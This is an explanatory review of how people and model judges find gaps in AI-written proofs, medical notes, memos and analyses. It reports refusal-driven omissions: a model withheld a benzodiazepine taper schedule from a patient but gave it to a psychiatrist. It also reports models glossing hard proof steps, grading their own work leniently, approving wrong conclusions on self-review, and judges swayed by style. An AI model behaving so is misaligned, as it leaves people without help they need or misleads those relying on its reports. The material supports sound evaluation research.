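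In one rejected proof, the missing step was probably true. A system called ProofCouncil presented the step as an established fact and cited two sources, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the step and came to believe it, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the systems tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". In one example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote a generally lucid proof but put a vague paragraph in place of the most important step, and the editors rejected the proof. One referee described a different proof by the same model as "not well written", although it was essentially flawless.

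A proof can fail because of very few errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned 16 of these proofs into a test for checking software. The referees had found 24 errors in 13 of them, an average of fewer than two per faulty proof. A reader who checked only a few paragraphs of a faulty proof could easily have found nothing wrong.

### Better proofs in October 2026

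The third batch, in October, had ten new problems and a penalty for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no solution. Specialists scored each proof for correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and scored its writing and its credit to earlier work separately. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had produced passing proofs for five problems in June. A system based on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none, and every proof it submitted contained major errors.

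According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a problem counted as solved if its proof scored at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this threshold allows minor errors that are easy to correct, so the proofs for the nine solved problems may contain such errors.

Anthropic's system, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems, solved three, and gave faulty proofs for the other two. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten, solving seven and giving faulty proofs for three. Which system is preferable depends on who will check the proofs. A specialist might accept three faulty proofs to get seven correct ones, while a reader who can't tell them apart might prefer a system that declines more often.

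About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative scores for their writing. Only one of its ten answers was wrong, so at least two correct proofs must have been poorly written. In research mathematics, then, the quality of the writing is a poor guide to whether a proof has a gap.

### What a proof checker rules out

A proof checker is a program that verifies a mathematical argument step by step. Lean, the system behind most of the recent results, requires proofs to be written in a formal language with exact definitions. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. A proof therefore cannot skip a step by saying "clearly" or "by standard arguments".

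Fukui, a psychiatrist, found the gap in the magic square proof by using Lean, as a journal's reviewer had suggested. AI coding agents did most of the typing. Lean's kernel accepted the surrounding argument only once the missing claim was stated as an explicit assumption. This verified that the theorem would follow if the assumption was true, but did not identify a mistake on a particular page. With the assumption written out on its own, Fukui could see that the sixty pages contained no proof of it.

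Models now produce checked proofs of major theorems. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. According to Fukui, within a day dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own computers, several independently written checkers had accepted it, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library had certified it.

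A formal proof that passes these checks has no unnoticed gaps, but a prose account of the same proof still can. Alpöge had not yet mastered the argument and did not try to write it out. One early guide for human readers is 265 pages long and reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses. It does not prove them, but it states them openly, so readers know what is missing.

A formal proof can also fail to establish the claim that people make about it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily this can happen with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's two lines of Lean appear to state the theorem, but they let the numbers be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the lines as a meaningful statement, although the statement is false and so can't be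 proved. A mistranslated statement that happened to be true would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by AI, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more. A reader who concludes that a theorem is proved because its paper comes with Lean code is relying on an unstated premise, that the code proves the same theorem.

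Checking still makes a large difference where it applies. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones within days of the release. They considered 14 repairs normal for research at this level. The three withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none came with Lean code.

### Gaps in published human proofs

Human mathematicians leave gaps too, even in work that others have relied on for decades. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to translate the proof into Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines.

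The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses (missing premises), but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists the project as a source of counterexamples to more than 30 published claims.

The most substantial problem was in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they reached the theorem by another route. Mathematicians' belief in the classification was therefore correct, although some of the published arguments did not support it.

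Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, discovered years after publication that an important part of one of his papers was wrong. According to Fukui, Voevodsky concluded that such errors survive because nobody checks a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail. This explanation, which does not involve fluent prose, fits the evidence that people check less when checking is difficult and they expect to find no errors.

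### Legal memos and data analysis

A legal memo has no kernel, but many legal claims have a list of elements that someone must prove. In a typical negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the other side owed a duty of care, broke it, and caused harm by breaking it. Suppose a model writes:

> The shop had a duty to keep its floor safe. It left a spill there for three hours. Ms Hale fell in the shop and broke her wrist. The shop is therefore liable.

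The memo doesn't include the claim that Ms Hale slipped on the spill. She may have tripped over her own bag elsewhere in the shop. A lawyer who looks for the sentence that supports each element will find none for causation. This method catches missing elements well, but it can't settle questions on which two good lawyers might disagree, such as whether three hours was too long to leave a spill.

Other people can partly check a data analysis in a different way, by running the same code on the same data, but this won't necessarily reveal that the code measures the wrong thing. In *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* (Rosidi, 2026), one file listed 40 orders with the dates each was placed, shipped and delivered. When asked for the average delivery time, the model answered 2.6 days. That was the correct average from shipping to delivery, but customers wait from the moment they order, and the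 average from order to delivery was 6.09 days.

Rerunning the code would always give 2.6. The error is the unstated premise that delivery starts when the parcel leaves the warehouse. A warehouse manager might accept that premise, so the question contributed to the error, but the answer should have specified which period it measured.

Neither average, not even 6.09 days, includes the 18 of 40 orders that had never shipped. Someone who concluded that customers can expect to wait about six days would be ignoring customers whose parcels haven't left the warehouse.

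Rosidi then gave the model its own answers and asked it to verify everything. In one review, the model corrected a row count but approved a backwards conclusion, and in another it changed a right answer to a wrong one. The demonstration used three small files and no panel of experts, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often. Measuring the rate would require several specialists to mark the same documents independently, because they may disagree about which premises a reader can fairly supply.

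### Whether written reasoning helps the reader

Models often explain their answers, and an explanation can make a gap easier to find. In the delivery example, the model's code subtracted the shipping date from the delivery date, so anyone who read that line could see that the model had measured the time from shipping to delivery. The sentence "Average delivery time: 2.6 days" did not show this. The First Proof referees could also identify circular steps and skipped cases only because the systems had written out their arguments.

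Errors can be harder to find in a longer explanation. Scientific American reports that models sometimes make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, or cite a result as if it were stronger than it is. One First Proof referee found even an essentially flawless proof "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were so tangled. Wen and colleagues found that training on quick human judgements can make a model's false arguments more persuasive.

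An explanation may also misdescribe the argument it accompanies. In one correct proof from the second batch, a referee found that the overview of the strategy was "at best misleading" and possibly false, although every technical detail was right. Someone who read only the overview would have learned little about whether the proof worked. Summaries of a model's attempts have a similar limit. OpenAI published them for only ten of its October proofs and called them "reasoning traces", a term Leech and colleagues object to because the summaries are compressed.

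Written reasoning helps most when it commits the writer to something a reader can check separately, such as a line of code, a named assumption or a quoted clause. Extra paragraphs that only restate the conclusion or dwell on the easy steps make a text more persuasive but no easier to check.

Someone without a proof checker can use part of Fukui's method by asking the model to list, as separate sentences, everything that must be true for the conclusion to follow, and then looking for support for each one. For the memo about Ms Hale, the list should include "she slipped on the spill". The model may leave that out of the list too, but if it is listed, a reader can easily see that it needs a witness.

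## How well reviewers find these errors, and what helps

Reviewers who list what a document needs before reading it can notice when something is missing. These lists are especially useful when one model checks another's writing, because models find wrong statements much more reliably than missing ones.

### Why omissions are the hard case

Omissions are harder for reviewers to find than wrong statements. A reviewer can look up a stated dose and correct it if it's wrong. To find an omission, the reviewer has to think of something that isn't in the text, with little to suggest where to start, because every text leaves out almost everything.

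AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by Fu and colleagues, measured how well language models find deleted passages compared with inserted ones. The models only had to compare an original document with an edited copy. They were scored on F1, which combines the share of changes a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. According to Fox and colleagues' summary of the results, F1 scores for inserted passages ranged from 86.2% to 99.5%, depending on the type of text, and scores fell by an average of 56.9% for deleted passages.

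Fu and colleagues traced the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, because a deleted passage leaves no tokens to attend to. When they put a marker wherever text had been deleted, models recovered much of their lost performance. Reviewers can't use this remedy, because they would have to find the omission before they could mark it.

Wrong statements can be hard to find too, if the reviewer has nothing to compare them with. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, then imitated the errors by swapping names, dates, numbers and units in other articles. GPT-5.4, working without sources, reached an F1 score of only 52% at identifying the wrong words. A price "per barrel" that should be "per gallon" looks normal to a reader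 who doesn't know the price.

### Omissions in medical advice

The best evidence that omissions do harm comes from NOHARM, a benchmark presented in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark now covers models from 2026. It has 100 cases based on questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated many possible actions, such as tests, drugs, referrals and advice to the patient, from 1 to 9 by whether the benefit outweighed the harm. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

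Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of them were omissions. Tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Counting only wrong recommendations would give that adviser a perfect safety score.

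The figures do not measure how often real patients are harmed. The grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might reasonably leave for a later appointment.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But physicians who used AI still scored below leading models working alone, and they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the advice they had elicited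 from GPT-5.4.

An omission can therefore arise after the model has answered, when a person decides what to copy. Some physicians may have left out a piece of advice because they thought it too obvious to write down, and they would still have lost points for it. Longer conversations with the model were not associated with better plans.

A second model can add some of what the first leaves out. When Wu and colleagues had models revise answers, scores were 2.6 percentage points higher when a model reviewed a different model's answer than when it reviewed its own. But the strength of the last reviewer mattered more than the mix of models, and some combinations did worse than a single model.

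Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as an omission. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 scenarios, most of which put the right medical answer in conflict with a model's safety training. In one, a patient has a ten-day supply of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and no doctor who will prescribe more. Claude Opus gave a schedule for reducing the dose when a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, but not when the patient asked.

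A detailed evaluation by Claude Opus 4.6 found harmful omissions in 551 responses. The study's main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had found none in 477 of them (86.6%). Gringras blames the scoring guide, which gives a low harm score to any refusal that directs the user to help they can actually get. Two physicians who used the same guide agreed with Gemini at least about as well as they agreed with each other. A more capable judge using that guide would probably make the same mistake.

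### Five hundred pairs of clinical notes

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran the most thorough test of model judges on omissions among the studies covered here. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, lists an address at Composo, a company that runs its own model judge. The company has an interest in the subject, but its judge did little better than chance on omissions.

For the test, Fox and colleagues needed pairs of clinical notes that differed by one known error. They could not use clinicians' notes as the correct versions, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the transcript of the consultation. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to match the list, and made a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. Attempts to remove a fact failed 44% of the time, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

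The finished set has 500 pairs, and the main evaluation used 495 of them. Of those, 293 have an omission and 202 have added or altered content. Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of a model judge, varying whether it checked only for unsupported statements or also for missing ones, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

Accuracy for each version was the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored below its correct counterpart, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. The judges' accuracy was 79% to 94% when the error was added or altered content, and 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

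Even that overstates what a judge could do in a hospital, where there is no correct version of the note to compare against. Given one note at a time, the two versions of the judge that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes, but also flagged 32% of the complete ones.

Rewording the prompt helped only a little. Composo's judge had an instruction that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it reduced detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of complete notes with all three wordings. An automated search for a better prompt found no improvement that held up on new notes.

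### Listing the facts before checking the note

The remedy that worked was to turn one question about absence into many questions about presence. "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" gives the model something to look for. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways:

- A pipeline of separate steps extracts the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, drops weak ones and grades the rest by severity. It then checks whether the note contains each fact, and flags the note if a critical one is missing.
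- A single prompt tells the model to list the transcript's facts and check each one, all in one reply.

| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline costs about 45 cents a note, compared with under five cents for the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact instead of giving only a score. The single prompt also requires letting the model reason. Without reasoning, the same prompt caught about 10% of incomplete notes in a smaller test, with nearly as many false alarms.

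The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact instead of one score for the whole note. A typical note has about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact hardly changes an overall score, even if that fact is a life-threatening allergy.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At these rates, the pipeline would flag about 49 of them and 22 complete notes. About seven in ten flags would be right, so they are worth following up. But about 16% of the notes it passed would still have an omission, compared with 20% before any checking, so a pass is only weak reassurance.

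Both methods almost always failed when a fact missing from its proper place appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. For example, a patient's allergy might appear in the doctor's reasoning but not in the list of allergies, where a colleague would look for it. The pipeline caught none of these 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. The pipeline was also poor at spotting invented content, because adding a statement doesn't remove any required fact, so it needs to be used with a second judge.

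Real notes were even harder to check. On 261 notes from commercial products, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the earlier audit missed. After Fox and colleagues reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it flagged 32.2% of those with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of those with no confirmed error.

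The pipeline might win because it lists facts from the transcript, as the people who built the test did. Against this objection, Fox and colleagues cite ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. A physician who did not know which judge had given which verdict sided with the pipeline on all ten. However, the physician is one of the study's authors, so an independent repeat would be useful.

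### A hundred errors in psychology papers

A reviewer of a scientific paper has only general knowledge of what such a paper should contain, with no transcript to list facts from. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) altered or deleted passages in ten psychology papers to plant 100 errors, then had general models and two commercial review tools look for them. GPT-5.5 found the most errors (71), and Reviewer3, one of the commercial tools, found the fewest (30).

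All the systems together found 93. Running one model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from different systems finding different errors. Litvak also cites a University of Chicago group that planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The best set-up found 71.6% of those errors.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted from one paper the disclosures about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

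The test's design may have contributed to this pattern. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, and deleting text was one way to make the next set harder. Without separate detection rates for deletions and alterations, the result shows that the hardest errors were omissions, but not how often the systems miss omissions in general.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could be numerous. The 11 set-ups in the published results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 a paper, to find roughly nine planted errors in each. Many of the comments must be duplicates, and others may be fair criticism of the original papers. Even so, an editor who pooled every system's output would need a lot of time to find the 93 planted errors.

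### Errors that barely change a grade

Many organisations use a judge's score to decide which drafts need attention, and that works only if serious errors lower the score. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested this by making seven copies of one good model-written project about earthquakes, each with a different fault. Seven models then graded every copy three times.

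| Planted fault | Average grade |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Invented data described as downloaded | 14% |
| An adjustment the paper describes but the analysis lacks | 90% |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 92% |
| Tests that check nothing | 92% |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93% |
| Causal aim, but an analysis that shows only association | 93% |
| Broken reference to a table | 95% |

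Only the invented data affected the grades much, because graders were instructed to give zero to any project that used generated data. Six of the models gave the copy with invented data zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%, as it did every other copy.

A small deduction doesn't prove that a grader overlooked the fault, because the marks cover 26 items and a grader could notice a wrong headline result but take off only a few points. Still, a manager who saw a mark of 92% would have little reason to open the file. In the main experiment, a grader's marks for the same project varied by almost four percentage points on average, which is more than the deduction for most of these faults.

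Models also graded their own final projects about nine points higher than other models did. Alexander notes that this partly reflects general leniency, because models that graded themselves generously tended to grade everyone generously. Claude Opus 5.5 graded its own work seven points lower than the other models did.

### Judges that trust an incomplete register

A judge that checks whether a source is current often has a register of which documents have replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether such a register helps, using 48 replacements among internet technical standards. Each faulty answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. Every judge given a correct entry from the register caught at least 47 of the 48 errors, and a simple look-up with no model would have caught them all.

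The researchers then removed half the replacements from the register, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The judges also had the title, date and summary of each old standard and its replacement, and could often work out from these that one had replaced the other. The table shows how many of those 24 faults they caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and faulty register | With a warning that the register is incomplete |
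|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer errors with the register, and nearly all the misses were answers that the judge passed without comment. Changing the entry from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore the judges' ability to catch the errors. Warning them that the register was incomplete restored it for three of the four judges, but their false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly reported a replacement for 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had only updated, a mistake it never made with the register when there was no warning.

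Shah and colleagues used short summaries and one unusually well-kept collection, so their exact numbers may not apply to medicine or law. But a register with gaps can probably make a judge overlook evidence it has been given in those fields too, so developers should tell the judge about the gaps.

### Whether model judges prefer style to substance

Early model judges often favoured whichever answer came first. Newer ones mostly don't, but many still favour particular formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five judges strongly preferred answers formatted with markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type, to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to neutral.

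Tone also affects judgments, at least those of typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, rewrote the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical model fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers were correct and the better one was only clearer, so the test set tone against clarity rather than correctness. The paper also found these models more biased than ordinary judges from 2026.

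In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) made judges choose between good style and good content, which neither of these experiments did. They rewrote each of 600 research ideas in several ways. Some rewrites changed only the style, while others removed supporting detail or added a logical flaw. A plainly written sound idea scored higher than a persuasively written weak one only 55.4% of the time. When style and content didn't conflict, judges scored the stronger content higher 50.4% of the time.

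Both figures count a tie as a failure, so judges that often gave equal scores could fall to 50%, the same as guessing, while seldom preferring the worse idea. Adding a program that identified the kind of style for the judge raised the figures to 89.9% and 75.9%. Gains this large suggest that style was part of the problem, though the program may also have learned to recognise the types of rewriting used in the test.

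Style does not explain every bad judgement. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 student mathematics solutions that a model judge had seriously misgraded. Rewriting the solutions in a standard format while keeping their reasoning left 88.9% of the serious grading errors in place. The judge had trouble following the students' reasoning.

People, too, can mistake good style for sound content. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Their rulings did exceptionally well on style and language, but none was consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right law. At first glance, the rulings seemed valid even to the examiners.

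Warning a judge about its biases, or asking it to reconsider its verdict with them in mind, may help. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports that both methods matched or beat ordinary prompts and specially trained bias detectors. The tests covered three models and factual questions with clear answers, so the results may not apply to a memo whose main fault is an unsupported recommendation.

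### Five checks on the hospital memo

A reviewer can check the hospital memo by asking one question for each kind of error. Some evidence supports asking the questions separately, since Fox and colleagues' judges did better giving a verdict on each fact than giving a single score. The results of Litvak and of Wu and colleagues also give some support for checking the draft with a different model from the one that wrote it. No study has tested the five checks together on a document like this.

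In the date check, the reviewer checks whether each rule is still in force. Looking up the current guideline on beta-blockers, and confirming that nothing has replaced it, exposes the error in "indefinitely". This check has the strongest evidence behind it. Shah and colleagues' judges were nearly perfect when they had a correct register, and Ahmed and colleagues' larger models almost always switched to the new answer when told when the old evidence had lapsed. However, both tests used clear-cut replacements. The advice on beta-blockers changed only for some patients, so the reviewer should read the new recommendation, not just confirm that one exists.

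In the definition check, the reviewer replaces each technical term with its meaning in its field. The memo's sentence then reports "a reduction in readmissions that would seldom arise by chance if the calls did nothing", and continues "an effect this large justifies the extra work". The words "this large" now refer to nothing, because the memo never gives a size. Wu and Xiao's experiments support supplying the definition from a reliable source, which made models much better at answering questions about redefined terms. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments did not involve reviewing a finished text. Iwamoto and colleagues' result is a reason not to rely on just reading the text for wrong words.

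To check for missing permissions, someone first lists what the task requires under the law and the hospital's own policies, without consulting the memo. Here, the question is what must be in place before the hospital sends an outside firm patients' names, diagnoses and telephone numbers every week. The list might include a contract with the firm, the privacy officer's approval and a secure way to send the file. The reviewer then looks for each item in the memo and finds none of them. This copies the structure of Fox and colleagues' pipeline, which extracts its facts before receiving the note. But the pipeline had a transcript to work from, whereas here a person has to know which rules apply. The evidence supports checking against a list, although the advice on how to compile this one is only sensible practice.

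To check scope, the reviewer can open the trial and write beside each conclusion who took part, how long the study lasted and what it compared. This could show, for example, that "all adult patients stand to benefit" is based on a trial of "patients aged 75 and over". Singha Roy and colleagues found that models drew fewer overbroad conclusions when they had the full documents and an instruction to match claims to the evidence. That is good evidence for making the writer read the source. It is reasonable to extend this to a reviewer who checks the text afterwards, but that still needs testing.

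The inference check has the least supporting evidence. The reviewer takes the claim that the calls "have already spared about one patient in 25 a second stay" and lists what must be true for it to follow. The main assumption is that readmissions would have stayed at 18% without the calls. Stating an assumption this way helped Fukui find the gap in a proof, but Lean verified the rest of that argument. Asking a model for an overall grade is a poor substitute, since Alexander's project lost only two points out of 95 for treating an association as a cause. For now, listing the assumptions is sensible practice, and from the list the hospital can at least see what to look for. If some wards did not join the pilot, the hospital could start by checking their readmissions over the same six months.
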